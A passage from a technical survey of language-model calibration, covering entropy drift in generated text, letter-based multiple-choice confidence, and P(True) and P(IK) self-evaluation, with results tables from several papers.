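More training data helped at first, but the improvement had levelled off by 30 million sequences. The problem was also worse in artificial languages with less randomness. LeBrun and colleagues caution that their artificial language is probably less structured than a natural one. Their models and training sets were also tiny by current standards.

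*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) identifies the softmax bottleneck as one possible reason why models give some unlikely tokens too much probability. The bottleneck arises in the last layer of the network, which calculates the scores for the whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers and so cannot produce every possible combination of distributions.

Models don't all err in the same direction, though. *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) examined three older translation systems. Two gave too much probability to their most likely tokens and too little to the rest, while the third did the opposite.

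Small errors in token probabilities can compound into a large error in the probability of a sequence. If a model gives each of 30 tokens 90% of its true probability, it gives the whole sequence about 4% of its true probability.

### When the model reads its own output

When a model generates text, its predictions follow its own words instead of the human-written words used in the tests on held-out text. Its calibration then gets worse as the generated text gets longer.

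A generated text has no correct next token, so the test here is entropy calibration, which requires the model's entropy (its average log loss on its own text) to equal its log loss on human text:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model's text}}[-\ln \hat{p}(\text{text})] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{human text}}[-\ln \hat{p}(\text{text})]$$

A single prediction shows how this relates to ordinary calibration. Suppose again that a model gives a 70% probability to an answer that is right 60% of the time. Its log loss is 0.696, but its entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611. The entropy is lower than the log loss because the model is overconfident, and it would be higher if the model were underconfident.

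Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found that the entropy of generated text was too high in all four models they tested. They report entropy as perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per word, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own. For another transformer, the increase was only from 28.1 to 34.7. The entropy of generated text started close to the right level and rose as the text grew longer.

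They also proved a limit on how far the entropy can drift. Let ε be the model's excess log loss per word compared with the true distribution, *T* the length of the text and *M* the size of the vocabulary. For a model mixed with a tiny amount of random text, which prevents any probability from being zero, the gap between log loss and entropy per word is at most

$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\ln M + \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right)$$

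The limit grows with the square root of the length and soon stops being useful. With ε = 0.001, 1,000 words and a vocabulary of 50,000, it is 15.3. The entropy per word cannot exceed ln 50,000 = 10.8, so over 1,000 words the limit rules nothing out, even for this extremely accurate model.

### Why tiny errors accumulate

An example from Braverman and colleagues shows that the drift can be that large. In it, a model writes perfectly, except that before each word it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching permanently to random words. This flaw barely affects the model's predictions on human text. The context never looks random, so the model predicts as if it had not switched, and reserving some probability for switching raises its loss by only about 0.001 per word.

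But when the model writes 1,000 words itself, it has a 63% chance of switching to random words at some point, and on average about 37% of its words will be random. The log loss doesn't measure this because it is computed on human text, where the model never has to continue from its own mistake.

Training leaves real models with the same weakness, though they fail less abruptly. They are trained to continue human text, with little training on text that contains their own errors. An odd word makes the next prediction less certain, which makes another odd word more likely.

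Braverman and colleagues prove that one can, in principle, correct the entropy without making the log loss worse by raising the probability of every complete text to a suitable power and rescaling. Unlike changing the temperature for each token, this requires a sum over all possible texts, of which there are far too many. They therefore also tried a correction that needs less computation. It looks one word ahead and adjusts each word's probability according to how uncertain the model would be after that word. In an older type of network, this lowered the perplexity of long generated texts by almost 20 points.

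### Whether larger models drift less

Cao and colleagues measured the drift in four families of base models: Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems, with 5,000 examples of each. For each example, a model was given 128 tokens of human text and generated up to 1,024 tokens. For stories and code, the input also included the prompt or problem.

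The log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, so the widening gap came from the rise in entropy. For each family, they then fitted a scaling law in which the calibration error is proportional to model size raised to some power. The exponent was around −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for code, with better values in the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The exponents imply the following:

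| Text and models | Exponent | Error left after tenfold growth | Growth needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, overall | −0.05 | 89% | 10²⁰ times |
| Prose, newer families | −0.13 | 74% | about 50 million times |
| Code, overall | −0.3 | 50% | about 2,000 times |
| Code, newer families | −0.35 | 45% | about 700 times |

Larger models alone, then, will not solve the problem for prose. But the last column extrapolates far beyond the models in the study, and the difference between older and newer families suggests that something other than size also matters. Cao and colleagues suspect changes in the training data, especially a late stage of training on better and less varied text. They could not test this because Pythia is the only family in the study whose developers have published the details of its training.

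Why would code be different? Cao and colleagues offer a simple model based on rare tokens. Suppose the token with rank *i* has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, and that a model goes off course whenever it writes a token that it saw exactly once in training. The share of such tokens is the Good–Turing estimate that also appears in the proof about arbitrary facts. After *m* training tokens, it is proportional to

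$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

If α is 1, the exponent is zero and more data does not help, because new rare tokens appear as fast as the model learns old ones. If α is 1.5, the exponent is −0.33. Cao and colleagues measured α at 0.92 for Wikipedia, 1.11 for stories and 1.5 for code. Code uses fewer rare tokens, so the theory correctly predicts that error shrinks faster on code.

The agreement is encouraging but rests on three datasets. The theory also concerns the amount of training data, while the measured exponents describe model size. Cao and colleagues assume that the two grow together, but the Pythia models all trained on the same text.

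### What people do about it

People who generate text from base models suppress unlikely tokens by lowering the temperature or by cutting off the tail of the distribution, as nucleus sampling does. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) treats the cutoff as an attempt to recover the true distribution from one that the model has spread too widely. This view agrees with what LeBrun and colleagues found in their artificial language.

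Lowering the temperature makes a model's text steadier, but its probabilities then match human writing less well, because good rare words become less likely along with bad ones. When Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 towards 0.8, entropy fell but log loss on human text rose. Entropy matched log loss at a similar temperature in small and large models, as one would expect if they drift at similar rates.

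## Multiple-choice questions answered by letter

When a model is calibrated on ordinary text, its probabilities match how often words follow one another. This doesn't guarantee that they also match how often its answers are right. Many tests of whether they do use exam questions with lettered options, because the probability of a single letter is then the model's confidence in a whole answer.

### From the prompt to the reliability diagram

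In a typical prompt from Kadavath and colleagues, the question is who was the first president of the United States, and the choices are (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson. The researcher runs the model once, without generating any text, and reads the probability of each letter at the position after "Answer:".

Ending the prompt with a space can distort the measurement. Vocabularies usually contain one token for "D" alone and another for "D" with a space in front. In ordinary text, "Answer: D" ends with the token that includes the space, so the prompt should stop at the colon. If the prompt ends with a space, the model has to continue an unusual sequence of tokens. Researchers and evaluation software differ on which ending they use. *Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) compared the two on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects.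 For the base model Gemma 3 4B, the ECE was 7.4% when the prompt ended with a space and 1.7% when it ended with the colon.

A base model may also continue the prompt with something other than a letter, such as a line break. Suppose it gives A 0.30, B 0.10, C 0.06 and D 0.04, which leaves 0.50 for all other tokens. If A is right on 60% of such questions, the model looks underconfident by 30 points. Many researchers therefore apply softmax to the scores of the letters alone, as Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, do:

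$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in \{A,B,C,D\}} e^{z_j}}$$

The four probabilities then add up to 1, and A gets 0.60.

He and colleagues kept the raw probabilities and examined what the other tokens do to them. They split the probability of a letter into two factors:

$$P(\text{letter}) = P(\text{letter} \mid \text{direct answer}) \times P(\text{direct answer})$$

In the example, 0.30 is the product of 0.60, which reflects uncertainty about the answer, and 0.50, which reflects uncertainty about the format of the reply. When He and colleagues gave Llama base models MMLU questions without worked examples, the letters had a low total probability, so the models looked underconfident. The problem was smaller when the options had the form "(A)" and He and colleagues measured the letters' probabilities after the opening parenthesis, because the parenthesis removes most of the uncertainty about format.

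Rescaling the letters' probabilities has much the same effect, but it can mislead if their total is tiny. If the letters together have only 1% of the probability, the rescaled numbers describe a reply that the model would almost never give.

The last step is to group the probabilities into bins. For their calibration charts, Kadavath and colleagues ranked the probabilities of all options and split them into ten bins with equal numbers in each. On four-option questions, three quarters of these probabilities belong to options other than the top answer, so most points on the chart lie at the low end. For the ECE, which covers only the top answers, they also used ten bins with equal counts. Several later papers instead use bins ten percentage points wide. After rescaling, the top answer on a four-option question has a probability of at least 25%, so the two lowest bins are empty.

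Counting all options instead of only the top answer usually lowers the ECE. For example, if a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 and the three other options 0.1 each, and the top answer is right 60% of the time, the ECE over top answers is 10 points. If the other three options are each right 13.3% of the time, their gaps are 3.3 points each, and the ECE over all options is the average of the four gaps, or 5 points.

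### Why one token per option helps

When a question lists no options, a model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" (an example from Kadavath and colleagues). Each wording could therefore get a low probability, especially the longer ones, even if the model is certain of the answer.

Letters remove this problem, because the prompt fixes the possible answers in advance and each of them corresponds to one token.

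By default, BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks built by many researchers, puts the word "choice:" before each option and requires the model to reproduce the full text of its answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration was worse in this format than with letters, even though both formats list the options.

The letter format also makes the test easier because a model only has to compare the given options. It can be rightly confident in one answer because the other three are implausible, but it may not be able to judge whether an answer is right by itself. Calibration got much worse when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above".

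### Gopher and BIG-Bench

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reported an early encouraging result for Gopher, a DeepMind base model with 280 billion parameters. Each prompt began with a statement that a "highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI" answers multiple-choice questions about the subject, followed by five solved questions and the test question. The researchers compared the probabilities of "(A)", "(B)" and so on as the next piece of text. Gopher got 60% of MMLU questions right, and the paper calls its predictions calibrated.

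The evidence is a chart of average confidence against accuracy, with one point for each MMLU subject rather than one for each level of confidence. It is a weaker test than a reliability diagram in one respect, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a subject can cancel out. Suppose the model gives half of its answers in a subject a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, and 70% of each half are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the subject's point lies on the diagonal, even though the model is overconfident on the first half and underconfident on the second.

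The chart is stricter in another way than a diagram that pools the subjects, because each subject has its own point and overconfidence in law can't cancel underconfidence in biology. Gopher's accuracy ranged from 24% in high-school mathematics to 84% in world religions, so its confidence had to vary widely between subjects to match.

The BIG-Bench paper tested the calibration of a wide range of models, using only their top answers. According to Kadavath and colleagues, it showed that calibration improves with model size. They say the Gopher result prompted them to try different multiple-choice formats.

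### The 2022 result

Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each trained on 850 billion tokens. The questions came from all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench and from MMLU, TruthfulQA, LogiQA (logical reasoning) and QuALITY (questions about long passages).

With lettered options, the points for the largest models lay close to the diagonal on BIG-Bench as a whole and on each of the other sets. Calibration was typically good even without worked examples, though examples improved it. Larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases. The trends in root-mean-square calibration error were much the same as those in ECE.

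LogiQA is hard for language models, so the good calibration curve on it shows that a model can be calibrated on questions it often gets wrong. TruthfulQA consists of questions about common misconceptions, and Nakkiran and colleagues exempt it from their prediction. Yet the largest models were well calibrated on it too, and larger models did no worse than smaller ones when the prompt included the options. One possible explanation is that the prompt looks like an exam. In training text, a list of options followed by "Answer:" usually leads to an answer key, and answer keys contain fewer myths than ordinary conversation does.

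Kadavath and colleagues also asked whether models are better calibrated on tasks they are good at. For every task in BIG-Bench they plotted the ECE against accuracy, which they rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

They found no noticeable correlation. This is what one would hope for if calibration is more than a by-product of being right.

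However, a weak correlation could be hard to see in such a plot, because chance inflates the ECE of small tasks. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the share of right answers in a bin of *n* answers with confidence *p* will miss *p* by an average of about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 questions in ten bins, this alone produces an ECE of around 10%. With 10,000 questions, it produces only about 1%.

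Although the overall curve is good, an appendix shows fairly bad calibration on several BIG-Bench tasks that have too many questions for chance to explain it. The 52-billion-parameter model and the smaller models also all came from one company's training process, so the results could not show whether other developers' models would behave the same way.

### Open base models since 2024

Developers have since released many base models that anyone can test. *Mind the Gap* measured the ECE of top answers on MMLU, with rescaled letters and ten bins of equal width. The prompt named the subject, gave the question and its options, and ended with "Answer:", without worked examples. These are the results for nine base models:

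| Base model | Accuracy | ECE, prompt ends with colon | ECE, prompt ends with space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38.9% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.6% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.0% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.3% | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.3% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 77.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.0% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
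| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.2% | 0.7% | 1.1% |

The accuracies are for prompts that end with the colon. Even a perfectly calibrated model would, by chance, have an ECE of somewhat less than 1% on MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions. The five models with an ECE below 1% are therefore about as well calibrated as this test can show.

These figures strongly support the 2022 result and extend it to four other developers. They also indicate that calibration does not depend on accuracy, since Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 70B have the same ECE although the 70B model answered twice as many questions correctly. The small models here are often as well calibrated as the large ones, whereas Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were clearly better calibrated.

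The table leaves out GPT-Neo 2.7B, an older base model whose accuracy of 24% is no better than guessing. Its ECE was 4% with the colon and 12% with the space. The top answer of four always has a probability of at least 25%, so a model that guesses can be overconfident on average but not underconfident.

*Mind the Gap* also varied the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B. With the space treated as part of the answer, the ECE rose from 0.5% to 1.1% when the letters were in parentheses and to 1.9% when numbers replaced the letters. Reordering the options made almost no difference, with an average ECE of 0.6%. Listing the options before the question had the largest effect. It reduced accuracy from 64% to 48% but raised the ECE only to 2.7%. When the prompt in that format ended with the space instead, the ECE was 6.8%.

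### An apparent contradiction

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) report much larger errors in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, a later paper with the same first author. They also tested base models on MMLU without worked examples, using a similar prompt that did not name the subject. The ECE for Llama 3.1 8B was 6.6%, thirteen times the figure in *Mind the Gap*. It was 5.7% for Llama 3.1 70B, 4.3% for Qwen3 4B, 4.0% for Qwen3 30B, 6.2% for Gemma 3 4B and 10.3% for Gemma 3 27B.

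The most likely explanation is a small sample. The accuracies of all six base models match multiples of 1/285 to two decimal places, which suggests that the test used only 285 questions, or five from each subject. On so few questions, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 5% by chance. Only Gemma 3 27B has an ECE clearly above that level.

This estimate assumes that the ECE covers only the model's top answer to each question. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe it as covering all four options, in which case chance would account for only about two points. But their results fit the top-answer calculation better, because one post-trained Gemma model had an accuracy of 58% and an ECE of 42%, and an average over all four options could not be that high at that accuracy.

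*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that the probabilities of answer choices were highly calibrated for most of the models it tested. The exceptions were post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. It used a looser standard, though, counting an ECE of up to about 10% as strong calibration.

### Medical exams and ten-option questions

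Base models are less well calibrated on some other question sets. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results on MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams. The ECE was 9.5% for Llama 3 8B, 7.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 4.4% for Gemma 3 12B, each with a reported spread of less than one point. These errors are much larger than those of similar models on MMLU.

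The difference may arise because errors in opposite directions cancel more across MMLU's 57 subjects than within a single field, and not because medicine is unusually difficult to be calibrated on. If so, the very low errors on MMLU overstate how well calibrated the models are on any one subject. The Gopher chart is some evidence against this, but it shows results for a different model, which was given worked examples.

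More options and other languages make a larger difference. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested three base models on two translated versions of MMLU. GlobalMMLU has four options per question and covers 42 languages, while MMLU-ProX has up to ten options and covers 29. They scored each candidate answer by its perplexity and normalised the scores into probabilities, a method that closely resembles the letter-choice procedure.

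| Base model | Four options: accuracy | Four options: ECE | Up to ten options: accuracy | Up to ten options: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 33% | 5.1% | 14% | 4.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 4.1% | 24% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 2.3% | 19% | 14.3% |

On questions with four options, the calibration errors are small even though the models got most answers wrong. This agrees with Kadavath and colleagues' results on sets of hard questions. On questions with up to ten options, two of the three models are badly calibrated.

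The true error for Llama may be much larger than 14%. Huang and colleagues also report that its answers on the ten-option set had an average entropy of only 0.39. The top option's probability must be at least $e^{-H}$, where *H* is the entropy, which here means an average confidence of at least 68%. Only 19% of the answers were right, so if the reported entropy is correct, the model was overconfident by about 50 points or more. An ECE of 14% would then make sense only as an average over all the options, most of which were wrong and had a probability near zero.

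## True/false judgements and models grading their own answers

When a base model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, it only has to compare the options in the prompt. A free-text question has no options to compare, so Kadavath and colleagues measured confidence by showing the model one proposed answer and asking whether it was true. They called the probability of "True" P(True), and measured it both for answers written by people and for the model's own answers.

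### The P(True) prompt

The prompt gives a question, such as who was the first president of the United States, and a proposed answer, such as George Washington. It then asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False and ends with "The proposed answer is:". As with other lettered options, researchers usually rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to 1:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{A}) + p(\text{B})}$$

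Asking a model whether a proposed answer is true or false turns any question into a multiple-choice question with two options. The model gives the answer a single probability of being true, whether the answer is a surname or a twenty-line program. This probability isn't split among the answer's many possible wordings, because the model reads the answer instead of writing it.

However, models can find it hard to judge an answer in isolation. In the experiment with "none of the above", even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and 20 worked examples did not help.

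### Answers written by people

Kadavath and colleagues first took answers from the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench. For each question they asked separately about the correct option and one wrong option chosen at random, so exactly half of the proposed answers were true. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated over most of the range but overconfident near the extremes, where answers with a P(True) close to 1 were right less often than P(True) indicated and those with a P(True) close to 0 were right more often. Results on MMLU were similar.

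Like the uniform guesser, a model that always gave 50% would be calibrated on this test. The 52-billion-parameter model did better, because its probabilities covered the whole range and answers with higher probabilities were true more often.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran a similar test on six open base models. They used MMLU questions, showed all four options, and asked about each one in turn, so a quarter of the proposed answers were true. The last row of the table shows the scores of a hypothetical model that always gives a probability of 25%.

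| Base model | ECE of P(True) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.1% | 0.193 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.7% | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4% | 0.173 |
| Qwen3 30B | 13.3% | 0.142 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.1% | 0.188 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.3% | 0.180 |
| Always 25% | 0% | 0.188 |

If this test also used only 285 questions, it contained 1,140 judgements, and chance alone could produce an ECE of up to about three points. The errors of Llama 3.1 8B and the two Qwen models are far too large to be due to chance alone.

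The two Gemma models have a low ECE, but their Brier scores are hardly better than the imaginary model's, if at all. They seem to be calibrated mainly because they give right and wrong options similar probabilities. Qwen3 30B is much worse calibrated than Gemma 3 27B but much better at telling right options from wrong ones. The reliability term of its Brier score must be at least 0.133² = 0.018, so its resolution is at least 0.188 − 0.142 + 0.018 = 0.064, compared with about 0.01 for Gemma 3 27B.

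Only Llama 3.1 70B does well on both counts, so the 2022 result clearly holds for just one of the six models. P(True) was still the best of the methods tested. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the base models to state their confidence as a percentage, the ECE was higher for all six, ranging from 17% to 52%.

### Answers the model wrote itself

Kadavath and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models can evaluate their own answers. They had their models answer questions from five sources at temperature 1:

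- TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions
- Lambada, in which the model fills in a word missing from a passage
- arithmetic problems, such as 5,476 plus 4,136
- GSM8k, a set of mathematical word problems for which the model writes out its working
- HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks

They then put each answer into the True/False prompt. Without examples from the task, calibration was poor. P(True) was typically close to 50%, and for arithmetic it was above 50% for almost every answer, right or wrong. Even so, the 52-billion-parameter model tended to give right answers a noticeably higher P(True) than wrong ones.

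Kadavath and colleagues call this setting zero-shot, but the prompt contained six fixed examples that they wrote by hand. They used the first prompt they tried and did not optimise it, so a different one might have given better results.

The poor zero-shot result also holds for open models. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, removed the options from MMLU questions and had Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models, both base and post-trained, write their own answers, which GPT-3.5 Turbo marked. The models' True/False judgements of their answers were poorly calibrated. More accurate models were no better calibrated, though their AUROC was slightly higher.

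Calibration errors on programming tasks were very large. The base version of Mistral 7B solved 27% of 62 easy problems, and its judgements of its own solutions had an ECE of 70%, even after Kapoor and colleagues had fitted a temperature on other tasks. The AUROC was 0.66, so the model ranked right solutions somewhat above wrong ones. Given that ranking and the low solve rate, the ECE could be this large only if the model was almost certain that nearly every solution it wrote was right.

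### Why a model's own answers are harder to judge

A wrong answer that a model has just written is often harder for it to dismiss than a wrong option chosen at random, because the model usually gave its own answer a fairly high probability. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 0.6, a tempting wrong answer 0.3, and two silly answers 0.05 each. A wrong option chosen at random is the tempting one a third of the time, but when the model writes a wrong answer, it is the tempting one three quarters of the time, because that answer has 0.3 of the 0.4 total probability given to wrong answers.

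Kadavath and colleagues tested this by having models of each size judge answers from models of every size. Answers from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model judged them. Larger models were better judges, including of their own answers. This suggests that the difficulty comes at least partly from how plausible the wrong answers are, not only from models' bias towards their own answers.

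A base model gets no explicit signal of whether it or someone else wrote the proposed answer, whereas an assistant's conversation format marks who wrote each message. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave post-trained models the same answers to MMLU questions in two forms, as the assistant's own reply and as part of the user's message. P(True) averaged 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own.

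Judging answers one at a time also allows contradictions. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) had the post-trained model Qwen3-8B judge several of its own competing answers to each trivia question. The P(True) values for a question often added up to more than 1, even when the model had answered the question correctly. This can't happen with the four letters of a multiple-choice question, because their probabilities add up to 1.

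### What 20 examples improve

Kadavath and colleagues found two ways to improve the judgements. The first was to put 20 examples from the same task before the question, each with a proposed answer and the correct verdict. This made P(True) reasonably well calibrated, but it improved the ranking of answers, measured by AUROC, much less.

One possible explanation is that the examples show how often proposed answers are right. Suppose a feature is four times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. If half of all answers are right, an answer with this feature has a probability of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 of being right. If only a fifth are right, the odds before looking at the feature are 1 to 4, the feature raises them to 4 to 4, and the probability is 0.5. In this second case, a model that assumes half of the answers are right will be overconfident by 30 percentage points on answers with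 the feature.

Three of the six answers in the fixed prompt are true and three are false, which suggests that half of all answers are true whatever the task. Twenty examples from the task itself could correct this. The correction would move the probabilities of all answers in the same direction without changing their order, so AUROC would stay the same.

If this is right, the same mistake could explain some of the open base models' errors on MMLU options, only a quarter of which were true. It would also mean that a model calibrated on one task needs new examples for another task where its accuracy is different.

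Someone has to mark 20 answers from the task before P(True) becomes calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues took their examples from the test set, which guaranteed that the examples resembled the questions the model judged.

### What showing several answers improves

The second way was to show the model five of its own answers to the question before asking about one of them. In the paper's example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The prompt lists James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington as "brainstormed ideas", then asks whether James Monroe is right.

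Showing the model a list of its own sampled answers noticeably improved how well it separated right answers from wrong ones on the short-answer tasks TriviaQA, Lambada and arithmetic. The model can compare the proposed answer with the alternatives, much as it does in a multiple-choice question. The list also shows which answers came up more than once, and an answer that a model gives repeatedly is more likely to be right.

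The gain was smaller on GSM8k and HumanEval. This may be because two long solutions are rarely identical, so it is harder to see from a list whether they agree.

Combining 20 examples with five sampled answers gave the lowest Brier scores in every case. Kadavath and colleagues also compared the accuracy of all answers with that of answers whose P(True) was above 0.5. The selected answers were far more likely to be right, and the difference grew with model size. But by this measure, the fixed prompt seemed to work better than 20 examples on GSM8k and HumanEval.

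A more recent paper, *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026), found mixed results from showing models several answers. It tested five models, most of them post-trained, and reports detailed results for GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Ministral 3 3B on three sets of questions. Showing a model up to three other sampled answers while it judged one raised AUROC by one to three points in three of the six comparisons, left it unchanged in one, and lowered it by two to three points in two. Kapikiran and colleagues removed duplicate answers first, so the prompts did not show which answers came up repeatedly. They call their measure calibration, but AUROC measures only how well the models rank answers.

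Newer models are often good at ranking their answers but poorly calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that many open models can separate their right answers from their wrong ones when simply asked, but that their confidence is badly miscalibrated, especially after reinforcement learning.

*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of a base model with worked examples, though it didn't test true/false judgements. It had Qwen3-4B-Base answer open-ended requests and predict how GPT-5.4 would score its answers from 0 to 9 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The predictions were much closer to GPT-5.4's scores than random guesses were, but they were noisy and often overconfident.

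Beating random guessing shows little, since a model could do it by always predicting the average score. The target was also a score given by another model, rather than whether an answer was true. So most of the evidence that base models can give calibrated probabilities for their own answers after 20 examples still comes from the four models that Kadavath and colleagues tested.

### P(IK): predicting success from the question alone

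P(True) can be computed only once there is an answer to judge. Kadavath and colleagues also tried to estimate, before the model gives any answer, the probability that it would answer correctly. They call this probability P(IK), for "I know".

The researchers added a new output to the model and drew 30 answers to each TriviaQA training question. They then trained the whole model, including the new output, to predict how often its answers to a question were right. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, for example, the target was about 67%.

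P(IK) is weaker evidence about base models than P(True) because the output added for P(IK) is meaningless before training, and the training changes the rest of the model too. A good result shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but it doesn't show that a base model already gives calibrated probabilities.

The table shows the results for two versions of the 52-billion-parameter model, one trained only on TriviaQA and the other on TriviaQA, arithmetic, Lambada and a set of Python functions from GitHub. Neither version was trained on GSM8k.

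| Test task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

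P(IK) was very well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions. This is expected from the theory of proper losses, since the model was trained with log loss to predict whether its own answers to such questions were right. The theory gives no guarantee for other tasks, where calibration was often poor.

The difference between ranking and calibration was clearest on arithmetic. After training on trivia alone, the model's probabilities already separated the arithmetic problems it would get right from those it would get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.928. But training on arithmetic improved its Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042, mostly because the probabilities became better calibrated. On Lambada, the model trained on trivia gave low probabilities to nearly all questions. Its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every question a probability of 50%.

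More varied training did not fully solve the problem. On GSM8k, the version trained on trivia was mostly underconfident, while the version trained on four tasks was overconfident. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) later reported that similar predictors, which are small and trained on a model's internal activity, work reasonably well on new questions from the same field but not consistently on questions from other fields, such as mathematics after training on factual questions.

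The gain from training can be large. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. But the first figure is based on confidence that the models stated in text, and the second on a predictor that reads their internal activity. If the models had information that they could not put into words, the comparison exaggerates the effect of training.

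It is also unclear whether P(IK) measures what a particular model knows or just how hard a question is. P(IK) does change with information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18%, which rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer.

Kadavath and colleagues looked for knowledge specific to one model by comparing two models of the same size trained on different text. On questions that only the first model answered correctly, its average P(IK) was 46%, against 41% for the second. On questions that only the second answered correctly, the first averaged 41% and the second 48%. Each model was thus slightly better than the other at recognising the questions that only it could answer.

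Later studies found no such advantage. Kapoor and colleagues trained models to predict whether answers were right, and Mistral 7B was better at predicting the correctness of Llama 2 7B's answers than Llama 2 7B was. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) likewise found that models predict their own correctness no better than other models do. In another experiment by Kapoor and colleagues, predictors did surprisingly well after training on data in which wrong answers had replaced the model's real ones. These predictors could only have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. Predictors trained on the real answers did significantly better, so question difficulty explains only part of their success.

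## What worked examples in the prompt change

Twenty worked examples in the prompt made P(True) reasonably well calibrated. Examples can also improve calibration on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and much of that improvement comes from showing the model that it should answer with a letter.

### Format and answer

He and colleagues split a letter's probability into two parts. The format part is the probability that the model replies with a letter at all, and the answer part is the probability of that letter if it does. Suppose a model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.12, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.02. The format part is their total, 0.20, and the answer part for A is 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 0.60. If the model answers 60% of such questions correctly, the answer part matches its accuracy, but its raw confidence of 0.12 makes it look underconfident by 48 percentage points.

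The format part multiplies every letter's probability by the same number, so it changes the model's confidence but never which letter comes top.

If worked examples raise the format part to 0.98 and don't change the answer part, the raw confidence rises from 0.12 to 0.59. The calibration error falls from 48 points to about one, although the model is no better at answering the question.

A low format part can also hide overconfidence. Suppose the answer part is 0.80 but only 60% of the answers are right. With a format part of 0.75, the raw confidence is 0.60 and the model looks calibrated. If examples raise the format part to 1, the raw confidence rises to 0.80 and reveals the 20-point error. Examples can therefore make calibration measured on raw probabilities better or worse just by changing the format part.

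### Llama models with no examples and with five

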